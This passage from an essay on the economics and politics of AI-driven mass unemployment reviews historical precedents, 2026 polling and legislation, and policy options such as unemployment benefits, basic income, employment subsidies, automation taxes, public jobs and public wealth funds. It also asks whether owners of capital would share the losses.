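Governments often lose elections when unemployment rises. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay from May 2026, cites estimates that each extra percentage point of unemployment lowers the vote share of a US president's party by about one percentage point. By that estimate, a two-point rise would have been enough to defeat Trump in 2024. The estimates come from changes much smaller than a rise from 4 to 30 percent, and the essay rightly warns against extending them that far. If they did hold, a party that would have won 50 percent of the vote would win 24 percent.

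In Greece, the governing party, PASOK, lost even more support. Its prime minister resigned in 2011, and its share of the vote fell from 44 percent in 2009 to 5 percent in January 2015, as unemployment climbed to more than 27 percent. The left-wing party Syriza rose from 5 to 36 percent and took office, and the neo-Nazi party Golden Dawn went from almost nothing to 7 percent in 2012. Workers held repeated general strikes, and three people died in May 2010 when protesters set fire to a bank in Athens.

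Greek democracy survived, and governments continued to change through elections. Golden Dawn lost all its seats in 2019, and the following year a court ruled that its leaders had run a criminal organization. Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, notes that trust in political institutions fell in Greece, Spain and Portugal as unemployment rose. But all three countries also cut public spending under pressure from creditors, so the fall in trust can't be attributed to unemployment alone.

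In South Africa, the jailing of former president Jacob Zuma for contempt of court in July 2021 set off the worst violence. His supporters blocked roads, and looting then spread through KwaZulu-Natal and Gauteng provinces. More than 350 people died, and the damage cost about 50 billion rand, a little under 1 percent of annual output. The official unemployment rate was about 34 percent and had been above 20 percent for most of the previous two decades. High unemployment may explain why so many people joined the looting, but not why it began that month. The African National Congress government stayed in power. Three years later the party lost its majority in an election, accepted the result and formed a coalition.

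Owners shared in these losses, since looters emptied shops and burned warehouses. Greek voters replaced most of their political establishment. But neither country lost its democracy with unemployment near 30 percent.

Where democracy did fall, leaders' decisions mattered as much as votes. The Nazis' share of eligible voters fell from 31 to 26.5 percent in the November 1932 election, and they had no majority when President Paul von Hindenburg made Hitler chancellor almost three months later. Brüning had already accustomed Germans to government by decree. In Austria, Chancellor Engelbert Dollfuss stopped parliament from meeting in March 1933 and began to rule by decree too. The unemployed of Marienthal, Austria, had withdrawn from politics, which may prevent riots but also leaves fewer people willing to defend a democracy.

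De Bromhead and colleagues cite the political scientist Nancy Bermeo, who concluded that poor economic performance does not consistently predict the decline of democracy. Mass unemployment probably makes collapse more likely, but the historical cases are too few and too different to show by how much.

### What AI could change

The people AI displaces may be better educated and better connected than those displaced in the past. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* notes that AI can do much of the work of programmers and customer service staff but little of the work of cooks or mechanics. Early job losses could therefore fall on young, urban graduates, who in the United States mostly vote Democratic. However, the essay adds that complex jobs combine many tasks and may be harder to automate fully, so simpler jobs could disappear first even if AI is less suited to them.

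Many professionals might keep working for much less money. A self-employed designer or translator whose clients switch to AI would be in a similar position to a German shopkeeper in 1932, who was still in business but much poorer, and not counted as unemployed. Germans in that position were the group most likely to support the Nazis. The comparison suggests that the unemployment rate would be a poor guide to political anger, though it doesn't imply that today's professionals would choose the far right.

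Organized workers have already won limits on automation. Hollywood screenwriters struck for almost five months in 2023 and gained protections against the use of AI in scriptwriting. US dockworkers failed to win a complete ban on automated cranes, gates and trucks in 2024, but according to Dorrell they secured protection against fully automated equipment. Both groups could bargain because employers still needed them. Once AI can do the work, a strike costs the employer little, so resistance would probably be most effective early in the transition.

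Automation would also differ from a depression because some people would be visibly getting richer. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that voters would be furious at being shut out of a boom, whereas in the 1930s many of the rich had lost money too. No study reviewed here measures this kind of anger, although the Swing riots are consistent with it. The Danatbank evidence also suggests that it matters whether people have someone to blame. AI companies and their leaders are famous, which could make them easier to blame than the often obscure causes of a depression. However, a growing economy gives a government far more money to compensate people who lose work.

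The anger could spread well beyond those who lose their jobs. The same essay cites research by Ansolabehere, Meredith and Snowberg, who argue that voters judge the economy by how people like themselves are doing. A teacher might keep her job but change her vote because her adult children cannot find work.

AI could also make it easier for governments to suppress unrest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that local governments in China bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, and that unrest was later lower in the areas that had bought more. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states have had to respond to citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If machines did the work and the policing, and AI companies paid most of the taxes, a government would have less reason to respond to the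 unemployed.

Riots could then become rarer while democracy became less secure. Owners would face less risk of looting but depend more on whoever controlled the state. The Chinese evidence comes from an authoritarian country without mass unemployment, so it supports only the claim that surveillance can reduce protest. We do not know whether an elected government would use such tools against millions of its own voters.

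### The backlash so far

Americans were uneasy about AI in early 2026, but few considered it a major political issue. When a Fox News poll in April asked people to name the most important issue in their own words, at most 1 percent could have named AI. A January survey by the polling firm Blue Rose found that AI was gaining importance faster than any other issue, though it was still outside the top 20. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* distinguishes this anxiety from a backlash, in which voters demand specific and often punitive policies. Most of the state bills on AI and work that it reviewed dealt with narrower matters, such as monitoring employees or using AI to hire and fire them.

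The essay predicts that a backlash will start if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points, a threshold it calls arbitrary, and there is a clear public narrative that AI is to blame. A two-point rise from the US rate of 4.0 percent in November 2026 would bring unemployment to 6 percent, the rate economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected for 2030 if AI advanced rapidly. If the prediction is right, politics could turn against AI long before unemployment approached 30 percent.

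Opposition has grown since the essay appeared, even without such a rise. An AP-NORC poll in October 2026 found that most American adults thought AI was developing too fast. On November 3, voters sided against data centers in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures held in ten states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). These votes meet part of the essay's definition of a backlash because they impose concrete restrictions. But opponents mainly complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). So the results are weak evidence of anger about jobs.

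If layoffs became the main grievance, *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* predicts that voters would demand bans on AI in some industries, a right for workers to refuse automation, and much higher taxes on AI companies. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Dorrell quotes, also expects "a massive fight" once AI visibly changes people's lives. Such resistance could slow displacement enough to keep unemployment from reaching 30 percent. But it could also come too late, because workers have the most bargaining power before the layoffs, while voters have so far paid the most attention to harms they can already see.

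## How far public policy could keep incomes and demand up

High unemployment does not have to reduce household income. In 2020, US unemployment reached its highest level since the Great Depression, yet the average household had more money to spend than the year before.

The Congressional Budget Office's *The Distribution of Household Income in 2020* reports that unemployment rose from 3.5 percent in February to 14.7 percent in April. The true peak was probably close to 20 percent, because interviewers recorded many people on temporary layoff as employed. Congress responded with two temporary programs. One paid up to $1,800 to each person below an income limit. The other opened unemployment benefits to more people, including the self-employed, and added up to $600 a week until the end of July. Together they paid out more than $800 billion, or about $6,300 per household, while average labor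 income fell by $700.

The poorest fifth of households had 10 percent less income than in 2019 before federal taxes and means-tested aid, but nearly 15 percent more after them. Across all households, disposable income (income after taxes and transfers) rose by about 6 percent after inflation.

Whether poverty rose depends on how much of this aid the measure counts. The official rate, which leaves out the stimulus payments, rose from 10.5 to 11.4 percent, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. The supplemental rate, which counts them, fell by 2.6 percentage points to 9.1 percent, the housing group NLIHC reported.

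Household spending still fell by about 2.5 percent after inflation, largely because people avoided restaurants, travel and other services, or found them closed. They saved about twice as much of their income as usual and later spent part of those savings. Congress approved another $1.9 trillion of support in March 2021, and inflation peaked at 9.1 percent in June 2022. Economists at the San Francisco Fed estimated that government support had added about 3 percentage points to US inflation by the end of 2021. Supply problems and the war in Ukraine also pushed up prices.

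### Why 2020 is only a partial precedent

Nearly four-fifths of the people unemployed in April 2020 were on temporary layoff, and by the end of the year the unemployment rate was down to 6.7 percent. Congress therefore had to support incomes only until jobs returned. After the pandemic aid programs expired, income after taxes and transfers fell for every income group in 2022, according to LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit care providers. Most people could cope because they were working again. With unemployment near 30 percent, many people would still be out of work when the aid ended.

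The sums would also be much larger. At current US output, the wages lost in the earlier example of 30 percent unemployment would come to about $4.8 trillion every year, nearly five times the cost of the two pandemic programs after adjusting for inflation. The government borrowed the money for those programs in 2020, when interest rates were very low, but it could not borrow on this larger scale indefinitely.

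Inflation might be less of a problem under automation. In 2020, illness and closures limited what the economy could supply, whereas an automated economy could produce more if customers had the money. But supply would grow unevenly. AI might make legal advice and software very cheap long before it could build houses or care for elderly people, so transfers could still push up the prices of housing and elderly care.

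### What automatic stabilizers absorb

Automatic stabilizers work without new legislation, unlike the measures Congress had to pass in 2020. Suppose a worker earns $1,000 a week and pays $250 in tax. After a layoff, the tax falls to zero and a benefit of $400 begins. Earnings fall by $1,000, but disposable income falls by only $350, from $750 to $400, so the stabilizers absorb 65 percent of the lost earnings. Once the benefit expires, they absorb only the 25 percent that comes from lower tax, and the worker has no income.

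In 2012, the economists Mathias Dolls, Clemens Fuest and Andreas Peichl simulated a rise in unemployment that cut total household income by 5 percent. Taxes and benefits absorbed 34 percent of the loss in the United States and 47 percent in the European Union, where protection was weaker in the south and east. The US figure is close to the 37 percent (25 plus 12) that the example gives if benefits replace only 12 percent of all lost wages, as estimated earlier.

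These estimates cover the period before benefits run out. Existing US law adds 13 or 20 weeks of benefits in states with high unemployment, but its main triggers also require the rate to be higher than in recent years. If unemployment stayed at 30 percent, it would eventually stop meeting that requirement, and the extra weeks could end even though no jobs had returned.

Congress let the $600 weekly supplement to unemployment benefits lapse at the end of July 2020, when unemployment was still above 10 percent. Researchers at JPMorgan Chase found that unemployed households cut their spending by 14 percent in August.

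Paying unemployment benefits for longer would solve only part of this problem. A reader of The Argument, commenting on an essay favoring unemployment insurance, pointed out that recipients must keep applying for jobs, which makes little sense if there are none. Even without a time limit or search requirement, benefits would exclude graduates who had never found a first job. Dropping the work-history requirement too would turn the benefit into something close to a basic income.

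### Seven policies compared

The table applies seven policies to the earlier example, in which about 44 million more Americans become unemployed.

| Policy | Effect on demand | Effect on the incentive to automate | Yearly cost, % of national income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment benefits that replace two-thirds of lost pay, with no time limit | Strong, because the money goes to people who would otherwise cut back | Small | 10.4 |
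| Basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult | Strong, but most recipients have other income | Small | 10.5 |
| Employment subsidy or payroll-tax cut | Strong if firms have work for people to do | Reduces it | 3.3 in Fornaro and Wolf's model |
| Tax on automation | Preserves some wages | Reduces it | Raises revenue |
| Four-day week | Spreads wages across more people | Increases it if weekly pay stays the same | Small |
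| Public jobs for all 44 million | Strong | Small | 5.7 |
| Public wealth fund of $7 trillion | Modest | Depends on how the government acquires the shares | Pays out 1.1 |

### Benefits and basic income

If benefits replaced two-thirds of lost pay, households would initially cut spending by 4.7 percent of national income, compared with 14 percent without benefits. The effect on spending also depends on how the benefits are funded. By Imas's figures for how much each group spends, a borrowed dollar paid to a worker adds 90 cents of spending, while a dollar taxed from an owner and paid to a worker adds 70 cents, because the owner would have spent 20 cents of it.

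The U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), a draft bill from Senator Ron Wyden and three other Democrats, would move US benefits toward that level. Every state would have to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits and replace at least 75 percent of previous pay. States could cap benefits, but at no less than two-thirds of their average wage. According to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026), benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 percent, and workers displaced by technology could get up to 26 more weeks while they retrained.

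The maximum benefit would limit how well the bill protected professionals. In a state where the average wage was $1,500 a week, the maximum could be as low as $1,000. The product manager in CitriniResearch's scenario earned about $3,460 a week, so a $1,000 benefit would replace 29 percent of her pay. Professionals account for a large share of consumer spending, so benefits that looked generous for the average worker could still leave a large gap in demand.

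A basic income would cost about as much as the two-thirds benefit, but only about one dollar in five would go to an unemployed person. The net cost would be lower if higher taxes recovered the payment from people with good incomes. A basic income would also reach people whom unemployment insurance does not cover, such as graduates and those who have stopped looking for work.

Payments with no work requirement may lead some people to work less. Eva Vivalt and colleagues gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years, and the recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group. The lost work is a problem when employers need workers, but a much smaller one when tens of millions of people cannot find jobs.

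### Subsidies for employing people

Fornaro and Wolf favor employment subsidies, or equivalent cuts in labor taxes. In their model, the government pays a share *s* of every wage and taxes owners to fund it. Workers' share of income rises from 1 − *J* to (1 − *J*)/(1 − *s*), where *J* is the capital share, and workers spend the increase. The subsidy also lowers firms' costs, which reduces the inflation that automation causes early in the transition.

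Their equations imply how large the subsidy would have to be. After paying the tax, owners have an income of

*Y*(*J* − *s*)/(1 − *s*)

where *Y* is output. Firms can sell everything they make only if owners consume or invest all of this income. The table uses the same parameters as before and again holds the real interest rate at 5.5 percent.

| | Capital share 0.43 | Capital share 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
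| Employment without a subsidy (100 = full) | 87 | 69 |
| Subsidy that restores full employment, % of wages | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Cost, % of output | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| Output without the subsidy | 93 | 83 |
| Output with the subsidy | 107 | 120 |

In the second case, owners have 53.7 left after tax. They consume 11.5 and invest the other 42.2, so firms sell all their output. A fairly small subsidy therefore ends a slump in which employment was 31 percent below its full level.

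The subsidy is so effective because workers spend all of it, and firms invest more when their sales recover. The tax also does not directly reduce owners' consumption, which depends on their wealth. Real owners might spend less, and real workers would save some of the money, so the true cost would probably be higher.

The more important assumption is that firms always have tasks that only people can do and lack only customers. If AI could also do those tasks cheaply, a 6 percent subsidy would change little. Ignoring integration costs, an employer who could pay $30 for AI instead of $100 for a worker would need a 70 percent subsidy for the two to cost the same. Employment subsidies therefore work well when demand is weak but poorly when there is too little work that people can do competitively.

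Fornaro and Wolf add that during a slump, a subsidy raises firms' sales and so encourages them to invest, but at full employment, the extra consumption leads the central bank to raise interest rates, which discourages investment.

### Taxing automation and shortening the week

Like a subsidy for human work, an automation tax gives firms a reason to automate less, but it also raises public revenue. In the earlier seven-firm example, a tax of $30 per automated task reduced automation from 65 to 35 percent of tasks. A $30 subsidy for each task a person does would have the same effect if workers' pay did not change. For every 100 tasks, the tax would raise $1,050 and the subsidy would cost $1,950. However, the subsidy would not require the government to identify which tasks a firm had automated.

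One way around that problem is to tax AI itself. In August, Representative Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) announced a bill that would tax large AI companies on the value of the tokens they sell (the small units of text that AI models process) or on their revenue from AI products, whichever is higher. Such a tax is easier to collect than one on automated tasks. But unlike a tax only on AI that replaces workers, it would also raise the price of AI that helps people do their jobs.

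Shorter hours could spread the remaining work across more people. At 30 percent unemployment, 70 of every 100 people in the labor force have jobs. If they went from 40 hours a week to 32, and employers hired other people for all the missing hours, unemployment would fall to 12.5 percent. If hourly pay stayed the same, total wages would not change, so demand would rise only because more of the money went to people who had been without work.

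A four-day week at full pay would protect existing workers but raise the cost of each hour by 25 percent. In the crowded market described in *The AI Layoff Trap*, raising the cost of a task from $100 to $125 would increase automation from 70 to 95 percent if AI and integration costs did not change. The shorter week could therefore speed up displacement unless people got almost as much done in four days as in five.

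Employers also do not hire enough people to replace all the hours lost when the workweek is shortened. Marcello Estevão and Filipa Sá found no clear gain in total employment when France adopted a 35-hour week. Shorter hours have worked better as a temporary measure. In April 2020, about 6 million German workers were on a program that replaced part of their pay while their employers cut hours, and German unemployment rose by little more than one percentage point. The program preserved jobs that employers expected to need again, which might not be true of jobs lost to AI.

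### Public jobs

Public employment gives people wages and produces services that others can use. At $40,000 per job, including supervision and materials, employing all 44 million newly unemployed people would cost about $1.8 trillion a year. That is much less than the two-thirds benefit would cost, mainly because the jobs would pay less than many workers earned before.

Organizing the work would be harder than paying for it. The Works Progress Administration, the largest US jobs program of the 1930s, employed about 3.3 million people at its peak, so this program would have to be 13 times as large. Many of the applicants would be office workers with no training in construction or nursing.

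The tax in Casar's bill would fund a smaller program to start. A new Work Protection Administration would give grants to states, cities, nonprofits and unions to create jobs in areas such as housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. The tax rate would rise with unemployment, so the program could grow as more people needed work. A higher rate would also discourage further automation, although it could slow investment during a slump.

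Senator Chris Van Hollen's Ready to Work Act would create paid jobs for people who are already long-term unemployed. Brown (2026), in *Van Hollen Bill Would Create Federally Backed Jobs For Long-Term Unemployed Workers*, puts their number at 2 million. At the same $40,000 per job, employing all of them would cost about $80 billion a year.

### A public wealth fund

A public wealth fund would give households part of the income that moves from wages to capital. Alaska has had a small fund of this kind since 1976, which invests part of the state's oil revenue and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The fund now holds more than $100,000 per resident, but recent dividends have mostly been between $1,000 and $2,000 because much of the money pays for state services. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend had not reduced overall employment, although more people worked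 part time.

Imas considers such a fund the most promising response to weak demand. He would prevent people from selling their stakes, since some would sell because of need, bad judgment or fraud and then have neither wages nor capital income. He also argues that a fund avoids the damage that taxes can do to innovation, but whether it does depends on how the government gets the shares.

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill in June that would quickly give the public shares in the largest AI companies. It would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, which the companies would pay in stock, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026) reports that the resulting fund would be worth an estimated $7 trillion and would first pay out 5 percent, or about $1,000 per person.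 Existing shareholders would lose half their stake, and investors who feared a second levy might put less money into new AI companies.

A dividend of $1,000 a year would help poor households but would not replace wages. Paying $1,000 a month at the same 5 percent rate would require a fund of $84 trillion, about twice the value of all the shares American households own. The dividend could also be unreliable. Leading AI companies still lose money, so the fund might have to sell shares to pay the dividend, and share prices could fall just as households needed the money most.

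Greenberg Gelbwaser and colleagues propose helping households build their own capital by saving. In countries where savings are already high, people could withdraw perhaps a third of their savings early if the government declared a long period of high unemployment. This would cost the government less than paying benefits, but it would help little where people had saved almost nothing.

### What lawmakers and AI companies proposed in 2026

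Many of the bills before Congress in 2026 focused on training, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act, for example, would create a federal trust fund for workers and communities and require the companies that benefit most from AI to pay for it. Training is useful when displaced workers lack the skills for existing vacancies, but it does much less if there are too few vacancies for everyone.

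Wyden drafted a separate tax on data centers to help fund support for workers. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) says the proposal would add an excise tax and remove existing tax breaks, including those for research and new equipment. Its revenue would depend on data center activity, not on how many workers AI displaced.

OpenAI published its own proposals in April, including a public wealth fund and safety-net programs that could respond quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The Decoder reports that the company also suggested higher capital gains taxes for top earners, corporate taxes on AI earnings, and trials of a four-day week at full pay. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory"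 and offers research grants of up to $100,000 to develop them. Notably, OpenAI suggested taxes it might have to pay itself, but publishing a policy paper does not commit it to supporting any particular bill.

The large spending and tax proposals in Congress came from Democrats and from Sanders, an independent. When Wyden released his draft in October, his party lacked a Senate majority, and Blake thought the bill might have little chance of passing without Republican support. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) described a more modest bipartisan effort to improve the statistics. Better data would help the government respond sooner but would not by itself replace lost income.

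### Why timing matters

A policy that is large enough to stabilize the economy can still fail if it arrives two years late. In the earlier calculations, once households have used up their savings, output falls by 18.5 percent if benefits replace 12 percent of lost wages and by about 7 percent if they replace two-thirds. Waiting two years at that stage to raise benefits from the lower level to the higher one would lose output worth about 23 percent of a year's national income. Later payments could restore spending, but they could not easily reopen failed businesses or return homes to people who had lost them.

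Delay does less harm at first because households can draw on savings. With a marginal propensity to consume (MPC) of 0.3, the gap between the two levels of benefits is about 4 percent of national income instead of 11.5 percent. This gives governments some time to act, but in the United States it may be little more than the six months for which most states pay benefits.

A government could easily act too late. Under Wyden's bill, for example, states would have until January 1, 2028, to meet several of its minimum standards. In CitriniResearch's scenario, a recession has begun by the second quarter of 2027, so the new standards could arrive more than six months too late even if Congress passed the bill immediately.

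The trigger for longer benefits could also switch off too soon. In the hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, the official unemployment rate fell to 10.3 percent as people stopped looking for work. If another 11 people stopped looking, the rate would drop below 8.5 percent and the bill's 52-week limit would no longer apply, even though nobody had found a job. A trigger based on the employment rate would avoid this problem, but it would need an adjustment for an aging population.

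A wealth fund takes even longer to build unless the government acquires a large stake at the start. If the government invested 1 percent of national income every year at a 5 percent return, the fund would be worth about 12.6 percent of national income after a decade. Paying out 5 percent of the fund each year would then provide only 0.6 percent of national income, about a tenth of the cost of replacing 40 percent of lost wages in the example.

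Supporters of early action accept that nobody knows how many jobs AI will eliminate. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026), published by the think tank Equitable Growth, argues that this uncertainty is no reason to wait. Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer who once built internet platforms, said in Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) that he had "watched policy arrive years after the consequences did."

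Acting early makes the most sense for programs that start automatically when unemployment rises, because they cost little if mass layoffs never happen. It makes less sense for a permanent basic income or a large tax on AI, which would have costs from the first day. Automatic programs still need working administrative systems. In 2020, many state computer systems could not calculate a benefit as a percentage of each person's pay, so Congress added the same $600 for everyone. As a result, about three-quarters of eligible workers could receive more in benefits than they had earned at work. Some workers also waited weeks for their first payment.

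## Whether the owners of capital would share the loss

The idea that mass job displacement would become everyone's problem combines three claims. The first is that owners of capital would lose money. The second is that they would lose security, because angry people would attack their property or elect governments that took it. The third is that they would therefore support redistribution, if only out of self-interest.

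Owners of capital can lose money and remain safe, as most wealthy Americans did in the 1930s, or grow richer while they become less safe. Flossbach von Storch Research Institute's *Will artificial intelligence cause mass unemployment?* (2026) cites a headline about technology executives "fearing for their lives", in a year when AI companies were booming. Frightened owners might pay for benefits, but they might also hire guards, move abroad or back a government that suppresses protest. They would choose to share only if sharing cost less than the alternatives and they could get one another to contribute.

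### Owners' income in a slump

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) find that owners earn less than they would if all firms automated more slowly. Fornaro and Wolf model a slump in which owners keep all their wealth and consumption, and workers bear the loss.

Owners' income can rise while the economy shrinks if their share of output grows enough. In Imas's first example, output falls from 100 to about 52, but the owners' share rises from 40 to 95 percent, so their income grows from 40 to about 50. In the version where investment shrinks along with sales, output falls to 37 and owners' income falls to about 35, less than the 40 they started with. Higher taxes or a fall in share prices could also leave owners worse off.

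Owners in countries that import AI are more exposed to loss. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* models such a country and finds that foreigners eventually own most of its capital. They would own almost all of it if AI license fees doubled to a quarter of output or more, which could happen if AI did whole jobs and its suppliers gained pricing power. Local owners could lose their position this way even without a crash or a revolt.

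### Who owns shares, homes and pensions

Most American families own some capital, but few own enough to live on. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances, about 58 percent of families owned shares, directly or through funds and retirement accounts. About 66 percent owned their home, and 54 percent had a retirement account, with a median balance of about $87,000.

Ownership by value is far more concentrated. In the Federal Reserve's wealth accounts for 2025, the richest 1 percent of households held about half of all household-owned shares, the richest tenth held nearly 90 percent, and the poorer half held about 1 percent. If a dollar moved from wages to dividends, the poorer half would get back about one cent of it as shareholders. Housing is more evenly spread, with the richest tenth holding a little under half.

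A wage earner with retirement savings is in a different position from someone who lives on capital. Suppose a worker earns $60,000, has $87,000 in a retirement account and loses her job. If benefits replace 40 percent of her pay, she is short $36,000 a year. Share prices would have to rise by 41 percent to cover one year's shortfall, and she would have to spend the gain long before retirement. An investor with $5 million in shares that pay 3 percent receives $150,000 a year without working, and the same rise would add about $2 million to his wealth.

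Pensioners and homeowners fall between the two. A retired person has no wage to lose, but payroll taxes fund most of Social Security, the US public pension, so mass unemployment would weaken its finances. A private pension depends more on asset prices. A house saves its owner rent but provides no income, and its price depends partly on what people nearby earn. Many people who count as owners would therefore lose more as workers, pensioners or homeowners than they gained as shareholders.

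### Why elites have shared power and income

Fear of revolt is the main historical reason to think that owners might share the loss. Britain's Parliament extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884 to people who could use it to tax the ruling elite. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that the elite did this to prevent a revolution. Taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1 (one person has all the income), fell from 0.63 in 1871 to 0.44 in 1901.

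The elite could have offered money instead of votes, but the poor had reason to doubt that the payments would last. A revolt is possible only at certain times, such as when the poor are organized or the army is weak. Once the danger passes, the elite can stop paying. The vote lets the poor set taxes even when they can't threaten a revolt.

Suppose that in their model 80 percent of households earn $10,000 a year and the other 20 percent earn $160,000, for an average of $40,000. The government can tax income at up to 40 percent and divides the revenue equally. A revolt destroys 60 percent of the economy and leaves the rest to the poor.

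| What happens | Income of a poor household |
|---|---|
| The elite shares nothing | $10,000 every year |
| The poor revolt | $20,000 every year |
| The elite pays only when a revolt is possible | $22,000 in those years, $10,000 in others |
| The poor get the vote | $22,000 every year |

If a revolt is possible in only one year out of ten, the poor will reject temporary payments and revolt, because they expect their income to fall back to $10,000 in most later years. The elite, which would lose everything in a revolt, extends the vote instead. If households value next year's income at 90 percent of this year's, temporary payments prevent a revolt only when the threat is present in more than about 80 percent of years. The poor can therefore win benefits without democracy when the threat is constant. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Germany, which had the most developed socialist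 party of the time, built a welfare state without extending the vote.

Other historians and political scientists give more weight to changing values, rivalry within the elite or pressure from the middle class. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that these contributed, especially to votes for women. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that many large demonstrations produced no obvious reform. The theory explains why elites sometimes share, but it doesn't show that enough anger will always make them share.

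Mass displacement would make the poor more willing to revolt because they would have less to lose. Acemoglu and Robinson's *A Theory of Political Transitions* gives recessions as an example of this effect. In the table, a revolt is worthwhile for the poor if at least 20 percent of the economy survives it. If AI cut their earnings to $2,000 and total income stayed the same, 4 percent would be enough. Machines are also easier to seize than workers' skills. But if AI made policing so effective that rebels could expect to gain less than 4 percent of the economy, the poor would have no credible threat, even with earnings that low.

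### If the state no longer needs workers

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make an argument similar to that of *Gradual Disempowerment* in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that governments and companies invest in people because people bring in taxes and profits, and because people can remove those in power. A state that depends on skilled workers has good reason to fund schools, roads and fair courts. If AI did the work, that spending would no longer pay for itself.

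Laine adds that AI would make money more powerful. Today, a rich investor can struggle to find and keep talented people, which gives those people a way to rise. But a company could copy a talented AI system as often as it could afford the computing power. People who already owned capital would then have a lasting advantage over people who had only their ability.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) applies the same reasoning to Acemoglu and Robinson's theory. European elites feared for their safety and also feared strikes that would stop production. AI could reduce both dangers by replacing workers and helping the state suppress dissent. Even feudal lords needed peasants to grow food and stewards to run their estates, so they had some interest in keeping those people alive and cooperative. Carvalho presents a complete break between owners and everyone else as an unlikely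 catastrophe worth preparing for.

Democracies spend heavily on pensions and medical care for retired people, partly because they vote. This spending is the clearest evidence that economic usefulness is not the only source of political power. But today's retired people earned their benefits by working, and most voters expect to retire themselves. Support for people who had never worked might be less secure.

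In a working democracy, the majority can tax owners even if they object. Owners' support matters most if they can block a tax, avoid it or weaken democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that an elite that has granted the vote can't take it back, and applying their theory to the future depends heavily on this assumption.

Where owners have a choice, they would compare the cost of sharing with the cost of protecting themselves. Suppose benefits and lost taxes cost 10 percent of national income a year, as in the earlier fiscal example, while a larger security force costs 3 percent. Capital in Fornaro and Wolf's model is worth about 195 percent of national income, so the 7 percent difference equals about 3.6 percent of its value. Sharing is cheaper for owners only if it lowers their yearly risk of losing everything by at least 3.6 percentage points more than the security force would. A yearly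 risk of 3.6 percent adds up to about 31 percent over a decade, so owners would have to consider the country very unstable to prefer sharing on these grounds.

Owners who agreed that sharing the loss was cheaper would still prefer others to pay. Someone who owned a thousandth of the country's capital and gave $1 million toward benefits would receive only about a thousandth of the protection it bought. *The AI Layoff Trap* describes firms with the same kind of incentive. A tax solves this by making every owner contribute, as long as they don't move away. Research cited in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* suggests that most would stay if the rate were moderate: each percentage point of wealth tax reduces the number of very wealthy residents by about 2 percent.

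### What oil states suggest

Some countries, which political scientists call rentier states, already get much of their revenue from a resource that needs few workers. Many of them have poor public services and authoritarian governments, a pattern known as the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a similar effect.

Outcomes differ widely even among dictatorships. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single ruler from the 1970s onward. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept most of the money.

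*From rents to welfare* (2023), by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, concludes that rulers of oil states provide generous welfare when they face movements trying to overthrow them, as Oman's did in the 1960s and 1970s. The effect appears only in oil-rich countries and only when the threat is to the central government. This supports the view that fear leads rulers to share, even when they don't need their people's taxes. The findings are less reassuring about a future in which AI surveillance could detect such a movement before it became dangerous.

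Norway shares its oil wealth without any threat of revolt. Its public fund was worth more than $1.7 trillion in 2025, or over $300,000 per person. But Norway was already a stable democracy with capable officials, independent courts and little corruption when it found oil. Research that Drago and Laine cite found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. This suggests that the institutions a country has before it gains the wealth matter a great deal, which is encouraging for today's democracies if their institutions survive the transition.

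The comparison with oil has limits. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and producing it still takes some workers. AI would give governments less reason to diversify. But oil states can sell to foreigners who earn wages in other industries, whereas a world in which AI had replaced most workers would have no outside customers.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in the average wealthy country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. The US federal government still gets less than 7 percent of its revenue from corporate tax, so it depends heavily on people's earnings.

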